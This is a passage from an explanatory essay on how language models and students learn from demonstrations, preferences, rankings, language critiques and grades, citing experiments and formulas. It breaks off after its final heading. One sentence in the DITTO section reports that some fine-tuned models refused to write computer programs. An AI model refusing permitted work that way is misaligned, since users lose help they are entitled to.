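Their method needs two ingredients for each type of feedback. One is the set of options from which the person chose. The other is a grounding function, ψ, that translates each option into trajectories, because a reward function can score a trajectory but not a sentence or the press of an off switch. The formula then makes a person more likely to choose an option with a higher reward:

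P(choice c | reward function r) = exp(β r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β r(ψ(c′)))

The sum runs over every option c′ in the set. The number β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and when β is large the person almost always picks the best option. When an option fits several trajectories, the formula uses their average reward. With two answers and β = 1, it becomes the Bradley-Terry formula used to train reward models.

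| Feedback | What the person chose from | What each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two trajectories on show | Itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | Itself |
| Reward or punishment | +1 and −1 | The robot's own trajectory (+1) or the one the person expected (−1) |
| Language | Every sentence the person could have used | A random draw from the trajectories that fit the sentence |

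Jeon and colleagues illustrate the differences with a robot that has to reach a goal in a room with a rug. If a person compares a path over the rug with a path around it and prefers the path around, that rules out every reward function that favours walking on the rug. This removes half the possibilities, which is 1 bit of information. But both paths end at the goal, so the robot learns nothing about whether reaching the goal is good. A demonstration of the path around the rug also rules out reward functions that penalise reaching the goal, because the person could have stopped elsewhere.

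How much a learner can infer from an answer depends on how many options the teacher had. Suppose the learner thinks it equally likely that the teacher wants deadlines (reward 2 for a summary with the deadline, 0 for one without) or doesn't care (0 for both), and let β = 1. If the teacher picked the summary with the deadline from a pair, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.88 under the first hypothesis and 0.5 under the second. The probability that the teacher wants deadlines then rises from 50% to 64%. If the teacher instead wrote the summary freely, and the alternatives were nine summaries without the deadline, the two probabilities become 0.45 and 0.1. The probability that the teacher wants deadlines then rises from 50% to 82%, because the teacher passed over more alternatives.

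However, nobody observes the options a demonstrator chose from, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess about them can lead to a wrong reward. Scheurer and colleagues limited their annotators' ideal summaries to 48 tokens. A reward inferred on the assumption that the annotators could write at any length would penalize long summaries as if people disliked them, even though the annotators weren't allowed to write them.

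Metz and colleagues used the same framework to compare six types of feedback in ten simulated tasks, most of which involved moving a robot or driving a car. A program generated 10,000 items of each type from the true reward. Agents generally performed best with "descriptive" feedback, though demonstrations worked better in a swimming task. Descriptive feedback here was a number assigned to a group of similar situations, so the result is not evidence about written critiques. It does suggest that feedback on a general feature can be more useful than feedback on one attempt.

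### When is language exponentially more efficient than reward?

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, worked out how much faster learning can be with text instead of scores. Their learner tries actions, receives written feedback and must find actions with a high reward without ever seeing the reward. It keeps a set of hypotheses, each a complete description of the problem, and discards those that the feedback contradicts.

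The transfer eluder dimension measures how difficult a problem of learning from feedback is. Roughly, it is the length of the longest series of attempts in which each new attempt could still have a surprising reward after feedback on all the earlier ones. If the dimension is small, a few pieces of feedback are enough to predict the reward of every other attempt.

The precise definition needs some notation. Under hypothesis η, action a has reward r_η(a). A verifier compares a hypothesis with a piece of feedback o and returns a loss ℓ(a, o, η) between 0 and 1, where 0 means that they are consistent. For a pair of hypotheses η and η′ and a series of past actions a₁, …, aₙ, let

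D(η, η′) = Σᵢ [average of ℓ(aᵢ, o, η) when η′ is true − lowest such average for any hypothesis]

D is small when past feedback does little to distinguish η from η′. A new action a is ε-dependent on the past actions if every pair with D(η, η′) ≤ ε² also satisfies |r_η(a) − r_η′(a)| ≤ ε, so hypotheses that past feedback barely distinguishes must give the new action nearly the same reward. Otherwise, the action is ε-independent. The transfer eluder dimension at precision ε is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, each one is ε′-independent of those before it.

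Xu and colleagues calculate it for a mathematics problem with L steps and S possible ways to write each step. The reward is 1 if every step is correct and 0 otherwise. Leaving out constant factors, they obtain these upper bounds:

| Feedback on an attempt | Dimension | 10 steps, 2 options each | 10 steps, 10 options each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | S^L | 1,024 | 10 billion |
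| The position of the first wrong step | S × L | 20 | 100 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | L | 10 | 10 |
| All the correct steps | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the top row grows exponentially with the number of steps. A learner with only the final score must search through whole solutions, while one that knows where the first error is can solve the problem a step at a time. In another of the paper's examples, which closely matches the toy case, the learner must find a hidden string of L zeros and ones. This can take 2^L attempts with pass-or-fail scores, but feedback that marks each digit right or wrong reduces the dimension to 1.

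Their guarantee requires the true hypothesis to be among those the learner considers. For any hypothesis, the learner must be able to work out the reward of each action and check the hypothesis against the feedback. The feedback may contain errors, but on average the true hypothesis must fit it at least as well as any other. If the learner's checks are slightly wrong on average, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the square root of the error.

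These conditions make learning possible, but not exponentially faster. The examples with an exponential speedup also need a reward that depends on getting many parts right at once, and feedback that addresses the parts separately. "Your answer is wrong" is verbal feedback, but it is no more useful than a score of 0. Xu and colleagues prove a weaker result for any feedback that can separate hypotheses with different rewards. After rescaling the loss, the dimension is no larger than the corresponding one for learning from rewards. By this measure, such feedback is never harder to learn from than rewards, but it may be no easier.

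The dimension can also overstate how hard a problem is. If the feedback identifies the best action but the rewards of all other actions remain unknown, the dimension can be infinite, even though the learner only has to take that action. The theory also concerns a learner that reasons about feedback in its prompt. Fine-tuning a model's parameters doesn't maintain a set of hypotheses, so it may not produce the same exponential gain.

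### How many attempts does a rare success take?

Song and colleagues prove that when a model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, reinforcement learning from pass-or-fail scores needs on the order of 1/p attempts to estimate even one component of the update reliably.

In the simplest version of RL, a failed attempt has a score of 0 and contributes nothing to the update, so the average contribution is proportional to the success rate p. The typical size of a contribution (its root mean square) is proportional to √p, because its mean square is proportional to p. The ratio of signal to noise in a single attempt is therefore at most p / √p = √p. Averaging over n attempts multiplies this ratio by √n, so the signal matches the noise when n × p is about 1. In the formal result, the number of attempts needed to reduce the chance of getting the direction wrong to δ is proportional to (1/p) log(1/δ).

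At a success rate of p = 1%, a model needs an average of 1/p, or about 100, attempts to succeed once. There is a 37% chance that 100 attempts all fail, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300 attempts. The model that Song and colleagues trained, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, began with success rates of 5.8%, 3.4% and 0.1% on three kinds of logic puzzle, which correspond to averages of about 17, 29 and 1,000 attempts per success. If the program compares attempts in groups of four, as in the landlord example, then at a success rate of 1% about 96% of the groups contain no success and produce no update.

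The proof assumes that attempts keep coming from the initial model, so it describes early training. Once the success rate rises, each success takes fewer attempts. The same analysis also shows that even successful attempts may change the model's internal representations in only a few directions and leave the others almost unchanged, a problem that is harder to solve by collecting more attempts. Song and colleagues prove that, under further assumptions, training the model to predict the text of critiques moves the representations in those other directions, but they don't prove that this raises the reward.

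### Teaching people by showing and by telling

These results assume learners that understand whatever they read. *Show or Tell?* (Sumers, Ho and Griffiths, 2020) tested human learners. In an online game, they had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect objects worth between −10 and 10 points. Learners could see the objects' shapes and colours but not their values. All teachers could see the values, but only some could also see the shapes and colours. After each of ten rounds, the teacher either replayed the level while the learner watched or sent the learner chat messages. The experiment used 164 pairs, plus 111 people who played alone.

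| Condition | Mean final score (maximum 186) |
|---|---|
| Chat, teacher sees shapes and colours | 100 |
| Chat, teacher sees only values | 59 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees shapes and colours | 98 |
| Demonstration, teacher sees only values | 105 |
| No teacher | 59 |
| No teacher, but the player sees the values | 168 |

Chat from teachers who couldn't see the objects' shapes and colours was no better than having no teacher. These teachers couldn't write messages like "pink is high positive", so they wrote about positions and what the learner had just done. Demonstrations still worked because a teacher can collect the valuable objects without knowing what they look like to the learner.

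Language and demonstration were about equally good in that game when the teacher could see everything. In *Show or tell?*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2023) then varied how complex the rule was. Objects now came in two colours, two shapes and two fills, making eight kinds. Each kind was worth either +1 or −1, so a learner with no expectations would have 8 bits to learn. A simple rule might make all blue objects positive, while a more complex one might make only filled pink and hollow blue objects positive. At the end, 208 learners stated the value of each kind.

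Learners gave more correct answers with language than with demonstrations, and the gap grew as the rules became more complex. The regression coefficients imply that the odds of a correct answer were about 1.2 times as high with language for the simplest rules and about 3.6 times as high for the most complex. Learners who watched demonstrations also tended to settle on a simpler rule than the true one, though the evidence was weak (p = 0.045).

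A second experiment, with 284 pairs, again hid the objects' features from some of the teachers. This made teaching by language much worse but had little effect on demonstrations. Three quarters of the demonstrations earned the highest possible score, so most teachers just played well and left the learner to work out the rule. This was easy for the teachers, but their learners struggled when the rule was more complex. People can also design a demonstration to be informative. In *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016), people changed their behaviour when they wanted to signal a goal, and a standard algorithm for inferring rewards learned more from these demonstrations than from ordinary performance of the task.

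The game resembles the classroom comparison between explanations and correct answers because each chat message or replay followed an attempt. Its results fit the prediction that explanations have a larger advantage when there is a method or rule to learn. But the game's rules concerned features with everyday names. Sumers and colleagues note that the balance between explaining and demonstrating may differ for physical skills such as sport, where teachers often demonstrate even though they have a specialised vocabulary.

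### What keeps a learner below the ceiling?

All the figures in bits are upper limits on what a message can carry, and a learner may take in much less. In the second 2023 experiment, one chat teacher who couldn't see the features listed the value of every object in every round. That list contains more information than a replay, so language had the higher limit even in this condition. Most of the other teachers could not use this extra capacity, because describing individual objects was slow and the learners still had to find the rule.

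What a learner gains from a message depends on the concepts it shares with the teacher, as the hidden shapes and colours showed, and on what it already knows. A critique that points out a missing deadline gives a model no new information if the model was already certain the deadline belonged there and left it out through a random slip. The most informative teacher is therefore one who knows which of the learner's beliefs are wrong.

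The training method further limits how much a language model can learn from a critique. Processing a message cannot add information about its source, a theorem known as the data-processing inequality. Suppose a person writes "Include every deadline, and leave out the reasons unless the reader needs them", and a model uses this critique to revise its summary of the landlord's letter. If the developer then runs SFT on that revision alone, the training data show the rule applied to one letter but don't state it, so the critique can teach the model no more than the revised summary does. The developer could preserve more of the critique by using it to revise summaries of many different letters and training on all the revisions. The classroom advantage of explanations should therefore shrink when each critique yields only one corrected answer, and grow when the training data apply the same advice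 to varied problems.

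## Do demonstrations help beginners most?

The feedback discussed so far comes after a student attempts a problem. A teacher can also start with a worked example, a complete solution that is the classroom counterpart of a demonstration. Experiments suggest that worked examples teach beginners more than practice does, but that this advantage shrinks or reverses as students gain skill. If models learn in a similar way, demonstrations should be most valuable early in training.

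### Studying a solution instead of finding one

*Learning from Examples* (Atkinson, Derry and colleagues, 2000) gives a typical worked example. A box contains three red balls and two white ones, and someone draws two balls without putting the first one back. What is the probability of drawing red first and then white? The solution multiplies the probability of red on the first draw, 3/5, by the probability of white on the second, 2/4, to get 3/10. In an experiment, one group of students studies solutions like this while another solves the same problems unaided. Both groups then take a test on new problems.

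In 1985, Sweller and Cooper published five experiments on school algebra. Students needed much less time to study worked examples than to solve the equivalent problems. Those who studied the examples later solved new problems faster and with fewer errors than those who had practised by solving, but only when the new problems had the same structure as the examples. Sweller and Cooper concluded that students may need considerable practice on a wider range of problems before they can extract general rules.

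*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effects from 55 studies of students from elementary school to university. The average effect was g = 0.48 (g is d corrected for small samples). Correct examples alone had larger effects than incorrect examples or a mixture of the two. Asking students to explain the examples to themselves lowered the benefit, although many researchers had recommended it.

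Examples help students even when the comparison group also gets help. Schwonke and colleagues (2009), in *The worked-example effect*, added examples to a computer tutor that already supported students as they solved problems. In the first of two experiments, students with the examples learned about as much as those without them, in less time. In the second, they again needed less time and also gained a deeper understanding of the concepts.

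### Why an example can beat practice

Sweller's cognitive load theory attributes the effect to the limits of working memory, which holds whatever a person is currently thinking about. A beginner with an unfamiliar equation has to keep the goal in mind, compare it with the equation's current form and search for a step that brings the two closer. According to *Developing Problem-Solving Expertise for Word Problems*, this search uses up mental resources the student needs to learn the pattern behind the solution. A worked example removes the search, so the student can concentrate on why each step follows from the last.

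Sweller and his co-authors call such a pattern a schema, and treat expertise as largely a matter of having many of them. They illustrate this with chess. Masters remember positions from real games far better than weekend players do, but both groups get only about 30% right when the pieces are arranged in ways that wouldn't occur in a real game. Masters do better on real positions because they have learned tens of thousands of them, along with the best moves for each, not because they have better memories in general.

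Some of the best evidence for the theory comes from examples that didn't help students. Atkinson and colleagues describe a geometry experiment by Tarmizi and Sweller in which the written steps were separate from the diagram. Students who studied these examples did no better than students who practised, and solved the test problems more slowly. When the researchers wrote the steps into the diagram, the examples did help. The content was the same, so going back and forth between text and diagram had probably taken up working memory.

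### When examples stop helping

Experienced students already have the schemas, so they have less to gain from a full solution. Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues (2001), in *When problem solving is superior to studying worked examples*, followed trade apprentices as they learned. At first, apprentices who studied worked examples did better on tests than those who solved problems, and reported less mental effort. Once the apprentices had more experience in the subject, solving problems was better. Researchers call this the expertise-reversal effect. One explanation is that skilled students still have to read the redundant steps and reconcile them with what they already know, which adds to the load that examples are supposed to reduce.

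Atkinson and colleagues relate this change to a theory of how people acquire a skill. Beginners solve a problem by comparing it with an example they have seen, and then form rules they can put into words. With practice they apply the rules quickly and automatically, and eventually they can often recall a solution directly. Examples matter most while students are making comparisons and starting to form rules, while practice matters most for becoming fast and automatic. Even experts may study other experts' work to pick up points of style.

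The reversal may also depend on the subject. Most of the research uses algebra, physics and other fields in which problems have rules. *Fostering clinical reasoning in physiotherapy* cites evidence that in less structured fields, such as legal or medical reasoning, examples help both beginners and advanced students, possibly because these skills take longer to acquire. Summarising a letter or writing an email is more like reasoning about a legal case than doing algebra, so the classroom evidence gives less reason to expect a reversal for those tasks.

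### The prediction for models

**Demonstrations should help a model most when it is weak at a task, and other kinds of feedback should become more useful than demonstrations as it improves.** A developer would therefore start with demonstrations and move on to other feedback, as OpenAI did with InstructGPT. Teachers do something similar when they gradually remove steps from worked examples until students solve whole problems on their own.

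The prediction has a weaker and a stronger form. In the weaker form, extra demonstrations help less and less. In the stronger form, extra demonstrations make a skilled model worse than it would have been without them. Only the stronger effect would be distinctive evidence that the classroom pattern applies to models, because most kinds of training data have diminishing returns.

Rankings are also an imperfect analogy for what the other students did in these experiments. Those students solved problems themselves, which is closest to RL on a model's own attempts. In many preference fine-tuning experiments, the model instead learns from pairs of answers that someone else wrote and never attempts the problem during training.

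### How to divide a budget between demonstrations and preferences

For *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) carried out more than 1,000 training runs to find out how a developer should divide a fixed amount of data between SFT and preference fine-tuning. The four tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers, following precise instructions and solving school mathematics problems. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, each either a demonstration or a pair of answers with a preference between them. At each budget, they gave SFT all, three quarters, half, a quarter or none of the data, and any SFT came first.

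Within each task, the demonstrations and preferences came from the same kind of source, either people or models. For mathematics, OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied both. GPT-4o also judged the summaries and the helpful answers.

With fewer than about 1,000 examples, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on demonstrations alone gave the best results. As the budget grew, the best mixtures contained a larger share of preferences. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples (1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preferences) worked about as well as 20,000 (15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 preferences).

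This fits the weaker form of the prediction well. It doesn't show a reversal, because at a given budget more demonstrations meant fewer preferences, and because more data kept improving the results when Raghavendra and colleagues used SFT alone. In mathematics, even the best mixture was only modestly better than SFT alone.

A small budget is also different from a weak learner. Testing whether skill matters would require giving the same data to models that differ in ability. Raghavendra and colleagues came close to this when they skipped SFT and applied preference fine-tuning directly to pretrained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The two smaller models improved little or not at all on any task. The largest eventually improved at summarizing and following instructions, but only modestly at mathematics. So the weaker models seemed to need demonstrations more, although model size affects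 many things besides skill at the task.

### The cold start

The cold-start problem is the failure of preference fine-tuning on a model that has had no SFT. It was most severe in mathematics, and a few demonstrations fixed it. When Raghavendra and colleagues spent less than 10% of the budget on SFT first, results on mathematics benchmarks improved by 15 to 20%.

To find the cause, they read 50 answers from each of several versions of the 8-billion-parameter model. The pretrained model often replied with a single word or phrase instead of working step by step in the format specified in its instructions. Preference fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs made it show its working more often, but it still didn't follow the format, and its accuracy barely improved. A version trained on 1,000 demonstrations and then 9,000 pairs used the format and solved many more problems.

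Their explanation involves the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before preference fine-tuning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the main method in the study, uses this copy to keep the model from changing too much. Write π(A) for the probability that the model gives to answer A, and π_ref(A) for the reference model's probability. For each pair of answers, DPO computes

Δ = log [π(preferred) / π_ref(preferred)] − log [π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)]

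loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−βΔ))]

The number β controls how strongly the reference model holds the trained model back. In theory, the best balance between earning reward and staying close to the reference model is

new probability of an answer ∝ reference probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the reference model works step by step 1% of the time and otherwise gives a bare answer. Suppose also that step-by-step answers earn 0.2 more reward and that β = 0.1. The formula multiplies the odds of a step-by-step answer by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability from 1% to only 7%. If SFT first raises that probability to 50%, the same reward raises it to 88%. Without SFT, lowering β to 0.05 would raise the probability from 1% to 36%.

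Raghavendra and colleagues got only slightly better mathematics results with a lower β, so the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model is unlikely to be the only cause. The form of the DPO loss may be another. If both answers in a pair work step by step, doubling the probability of both leaves Δ unchanged, so the loss does not directly reward the format they share. The loss can also fall when the rejected answer becomes less probable and the preferred answer's probability does not change. SFT, by contrast, raises the probability of the demonstration, including its format.

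Neither cause has much to do with cognitive load. Problems overload students by making them search for a solution, but DPO supplies both answers, so the model doesn't have to search. The model also has no working memory that fills up during training and leaves no room for learning. It is more like a pupil who has some idea how to do the sums but has only ever written down final answers.

Demonstrations should help most on problems with many interacting steps if cognitive load explains their benefit, and on problems whose required format is unlike the model's usual one if format explains it. The school mathematics problems in this study had both characteristics, so a cleaner test would use difficult problems in a format the pretrained model already tends to use. If a few demonstrations still produced a large gain, format alone would not explain it.

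RL on a model's own attempts is closer to the classroom case because it involves search. If a few demonstrations raise a model's success rate from 0.1% to 5%, it needs about 20 attempts per success instead of 1,000. Like a worked example, the demonstrations shorten the learner's search, but here the saving is in computing time.

### What each kind of data costs

The best mixture also depends on prices. Raghavendra and colleagues paid for GPT-4o's answers and took the prices for human work from earlier papers. The times in the last row come from Scheurer and colleagues, who timed people writing and comparing short summaries.

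| Source of the data | One demonstration | One preference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, school mathematics | $0.0023 | $0.0011 | 2.1 |
| People, published prices | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.67 | 0.7 to 1.5 |
| People, time per summary | 195.5 seconds | 61.5 seconds | 3.2 |

Raghavendra and colleagues describe the price ratio between human demonstrations and human preferences as between 1 and 2, but their figures give 0.7 to 1.5. By those figures, demonstrations would cost about as much as preferences, which seems too cheap because demonstrations take annotators longer. The price for demonstrations comes from a 2021 paper on Dynabench, a platform for building benchmarks, and a long answer by a specialist could cost far more.

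They also simulated cost ratios between demonstrations and preferences from 10:1 to 1:5. Under most of them, it was worth buying some demonstrations first and then mostly preferences. A larger share of demonstrations was worthwhile only when the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than preferences. At $0.75 per demonstration, the mixture of 5,000 examples would cost about $3,450, compared with $14,600 for the set of 20,000 that it matched.

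These results cover only models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, for which training is cheap enough to leave out of the budget. They also cover only offline methods, which train on a fixed set of answers. In RL with a reward model, the model being trained keeps producing new answers to be scored, so the same set of comparisons might improve it more, and the best way to divide the budget could be different.

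### Why a robot should watch before it asks

Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) also put demonstrations first, but by a different argument, in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. Their robot tries to infer what a person wants by watching demonstrations, which give it a rough idea, and then showing the person pairs of movements and asking which is better. They proved that this order gives the robot at least as much information as asking first.

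This is because a robot that has seen a demonstration can ask better questions. In the earlier example of a teacher with ten yes-or-no wishes about summaries, suppose one demonstration reveals six of them. A learner who sees it first can use four questions to settle the other four, for a total of 10 bits. A learner who asks its four questions first doesn't know which wishes the demonstration will reveal. On average, 2.4 of its questions will be about wishes the demonstration reveals anyway, so it ends up with 7.6 bits.

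The proof is straightforward for a single question but less secure for a long series, because the robot always picks the best next question, and those choices don't always produce the best series. In simulations with four tasks, watching demonstrations first was consistently but only slightly better than asking questions first.

The demonstration mattered more than the order. In one set of simulations, a robot that had seen a single demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. More demonstrations didn't always help. On a task with a hard-to-control robot arm, the robot learned more slowly when it started with three demonstrations than with one, and Bıyık and colleagues blame the poor quality of the demonstrations. Something similar could happen with language models if annotators find a task easier to judge than to do.

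This argument does not apply to the runs by Raghavendra and colleagues, because nobody chose the preference pairs based on the demonstrations. An ideal learner with a fixed set of demonstrations and preferences would reach the same conclusions in either order. If order matters for a language model trained on fixed data, the training method must be the cause, as it seems to be in the cold start. The theorem is relevant when a developer uses the model after SFT to decide which comparisons to collect.

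### A handful of demonstrations for a capable model

All this suggests using demonstrations for beginners and preferences for more advanced learners. But *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback* (Shaikh, Lam and colleagues, 2024) describes a case where a few demonstrations were very useful to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. Its method, DITTO, teaches a model one person's writing style from fewer than ten samples.

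DITTO starts with a short round of SFT on the samples. The model then writes its own answers to the same prompts, and the method relies on the assumption that the person would prefer the original sample to all of them. This yields many comparisons without more work from the person. DPO trains the model on these pairs, the model writes new answers, and the cycle repeats. Most of the comparisons (70%) pair a sample with the model's latest answers, and 20% pair a sample with answers from earlier rounds. The remaining 10% pair later answers with earlier ones, on the assumption that the model has been improving.

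Shaikh and colleagues tested DITTO on emails, blog posts and news articles by 20 writers, with seven samples from each. GPT-4 judged which of two texts was closer to the writer's own work. DITTO won 77% of its comparisons with other methods, about 12 percentage points more than SFT alone. In a separate study, 16 people wrote four emails each, often by editing a draft from GPT-4, and then judged the generated texts themselves. DITTO won 69% of the comparisons and SFT 56%. Prompts in which the participants described what they wanted won only 47%, so their examples conveyed their style better than their descriptions did.

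One of the researchers also labelled 500 pairs of answers to test whether preferences could replace demonstrations. Training on pairs from the original model never matched DITTO with four demonstrations. Even with pairs from a model that had already been given the demonstrations, matching it took more than 500. The test involved only one person, but the difference makes sense in terms of information. Five hundred comparisons carry at most 500 bits, while four 200-token emails carry 800 if each token carries one bit. Most of those bits concern wording, which is what the model has to learn to write like a particular person.

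The result partly fits the classroom pattern, because the model was experienced at writing emails in general but a beginner at writing like this person. Atkinson and colleagues had also noted that experts study examples for style. The model still needed general skill. When Shaikh and colleagues started from a version without instruction training, SFT on the samples won only about 10% of its comparisons with DITTO.

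DITTO also compares the demonstration with the model's own attempts, which SFT does not do. When the program generated all the attempts at the start instead of producing new ones during training, the win rate fell from 70% to 57%. But some of the trained models lost other skills and refused to write computer programs until the researchers switched off the additional parameters for those requests.

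### Does SFT memorise while reinforcement learning generalises?

A loss of other skills is closer to the stronger prediction, that demonstrations harm an already capable learner. The best-known evidence for such harm comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues gave a model a short round of SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL. Neither used human feedback.

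One task was a card game in which the model combined four numbers to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. More SFT lowered accuracy under the new rule from 11.5% to 3.4%, while RL raised it to 15%. In a navigation task, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use left and right. More SFT lowered its accuracy on the new directions from 81% to 1%, while RL raised it to 92%.

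Sweller and Cooper's students also improved only on problems that resembled their examples, but they didn't get worse at the others. A skilled student can skim or ignore an example, but SFT changes the model's parameters whether or not the model needed the example, so this harm has a different cause from the expertise-reversal effect. The initial round of SFT was still useful as another kind of cold start, because without it the model followed instructions too poorly for RL to work.

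Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) dispute the general conclusion in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*. They studied the same card game and a puzzle about pushing boxes, and traced much of SFT's failure to training with one fixed set of instructions. If the instructions never change, a model can lower its loss without using them. When they varied the instructions, SFT models performed much better under new rules. Demonstrations that included step-by-step reasoning also helped with harder problems, and the combination matched or beat RL. On this evidence, the narrowness came largely from the demonstrations, and a developer can correct it with a wider range of problems, as Sweller and Cooper suggested for students.

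*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared models that had learned a new task equally well and found that RL preserved more of their old skills than SFT did. The amount of forgetting depended mainly on how far training had moved the model's answers on the new task from its original ones. RL tends to move them less because it chooses among answers the model already gives. But when the researchers built demonstrations that were correct and as close as possible to the model's original answers, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL.

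How far demonstrations should be from a model's usual answers therefore depends on how capable the model is. A pretrained model that replies in single words needs demonstrations unlike its own answers, because preferences alone will hardly change its format. Unfamiliar text can do more harm to a capable model, which may do better with corrections to its own answers, as in on-policy distillation, where a stronger model guides what the learner writes.

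## What do students and models learn from grades and rankings alone?

After a first round of demonstrations, developers usually train models on preferences. OpenAI and many later developers have improved their models a great deal with rankings. This seems to conflict with classroom research, because most meta-analyses find right-or-wrong marks the least effective type of feedback, and a ranking contains no more advice than a mark. Part of the explanation is that a model can learn far more from a ranked pair of answers than a pupil can from a class rank.

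### Grades, comments or both

In *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation*, Butler (1988) gave Israeli pupils aged about twelve two puzzles in each of three sessions. In one they made words from a set of letters, and in the other they came up with ideas, such as new uses for an object. After each of the first two sessions, four classes received comments, four received grades and four received both. Each comment was one sentence, for example that the pupil had found quite a few correct words but could perhaps find more long ones. The grades followed a curve from 40 to 99, and the experimenters explained that they showed how each pupil had done relative to the class, so they were closer to a class rank than to a mark against a fixed standard. Before the third session, the pupils learned that nobody would evaluate their new answers.

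Butler analysed the results of 132 pupils, half from the top quarter of their class and half from the bottom. These are the averages for the two halves together:

| Feedback | Word puzzle, first and third session | Ideas puzzle, first and third session | Interest (1 to 7), first and third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 14.5, then 18.9 | 14.8, then 19.6 | 6.0, then 6.5 |
| Grades | 14.8, then 12.5 | 15.0, then 11.7 | 6.3, then 4.4 |
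| Both | 14.6, then 8.8 | 14.4, then 12.1 | 6.3, then 4.9 |

Adding a grade to a comment removed the comment's benefit. Among pupils advised to find more short words, 87% of those who received only comments did so, compared with 31% of those who also received a grade. Only 45% of the pupils who received both could later recall any part of a comment. Butler argues that this happened because grades turned pupils' attention from the puzzle to their own standing.

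The experiment lasted three days and used puzzles, so it measured performance more than school learning. Butler assigned whole classes to each kind of feedback but analysed the pupils as if they were independent, which makes the results look more precise than they are. The experiment also had no group without feedback. Even so, *Grades Versus Comments* (Guskey, 2019) reports that writers and consultants typically cite this study when they urge teachers to give comments instead of grades.

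Other experiments have not found that grades cancel out the benefits of comments. An article in Kappan, an education magazine, describes a 1958 study by Page in which a score and grade alone did not improve pupils' learning, but grades with comments raised their later scores. In a 2015 dissertation, *Grade Expectations*, Koenka assigned 13 classes at a girls' school to different kinds of feedback. Pupils who received grades with comments became less confident in their abilities, but their intrinsic motivation rose, as it did among pupils who received only comments.

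*Should You Show the Grade?* (Panadero and Sánchez-Iglesias, 2026) describes a longer test with 99 pupils in four history classes in Madrid. Every pupil received written comments on four tasks over two months, and the teachers showed the grade in one phase and withheld it in the other. Performance fell when teachers first showed grades and rose when they first withheld them. Both effects had faded by the next task, so the pupils seem to have reacted more to the change than to the grades themselves.

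### Achievement and motivation

*A meta-analysis on the impact of grades and comments on academic motivation* (Koenka, Linnenbrink-Garcia and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies from primary and secondary schools and analysed achievement and motivation separately. Grades raised achievement but lowered motivation compared with no feedback. They led to lower achievement and less favourable motivation than comments did. Some of the effects on motivation were very small.

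Only the results for achievement suggest a prediction for models, because a model has no self-esteem for a low grade to hurt. Pupils achieved more with grades than with no feedback, but less than with comments. The other meta-analyses found roughly the same position for right-or-wrong marks. But even the gain over no feedback may come partly from motivation, because a pupil who gets a poor grade can decide to study harder and then learn things that weren't in the grade.

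Studies of class rank show that students' results can depend heavily on effort. Azmat and Iriberri (2010), in *The Importance of Relative Performance Feedback Information*, studied a Spanish high school that for one year let students see how far they were above or below the class average. Grades rose by 5%, and the gain disappeared when the school stopped providing the information. In *Rank as an Inherent Incentive* (2012), Tran and Zeckhauser found that Vietnamese students preparing for an English test did better if they knew they would learn their rank, even when no reward depended on it.

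A randomised experiment at a Spanish university had the opposite result. *What You Don't Know… Can't Hurt You?* (Azmat, Bagues and colleagues, 2019) found that students who learned their position in the grade distribution initially passed fewer exams than other students, though they later caught up. The drop came from students who had thought they ranked lower than they did. These students were also more satisfied with their studies, so they may have studied less once they knew their real rank.

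Finding out their rank changed how hard these students worked, and whether they worked more or less depended on the rank they had expected. It did not teach them how to solve a problem. A training program sets how much computation a model gets, regardless of the model's rank. Class-rank studies therefore give no reason to expect that rankings would help or harm models in the same way.

### Studying a contrast

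A pupil can also learn from a comparison by studying the things compared. In one classroom experiment, seventh-graders compared two correct solutions to the same equation, explained why both gave the same answer, and said which method was better. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, pooled 57 experiments of this kind, with 336 separate tests of learning. The average effect was d = 0.50. It was 0.37 when the control group studied the same cases one after the other, so that only the comparison differed.

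The effect depended heavily on what the students looked for. It was 0.68 when they looked for similarities, 0.28 when they looked for both similarities and differences, and −0.19 when they looked only for differences. The last figure comes from seven tests in a single experiment, so it may not mean much. Students learned most, with an effect of 1.18, when they looked for similarities and the teacher then explained the general principle. Receiving the principle first was no better than not receiving it. The advantage also faded, from 0.57 on immediate tests to 0.22 on tests given on a later day.

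A ranked pupil receives a position and may never see anyone else's work, whereas a pupil who studies a contrast sees two complete pieces of work and may not need to hear which is better. Preference fine-tuning data contain both complete answers and the judgement. This is closer to studying a contrast than to being ranked, so the poor results for grades don't imply that preferences will teach models little.

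### How InstructGPT used rankings

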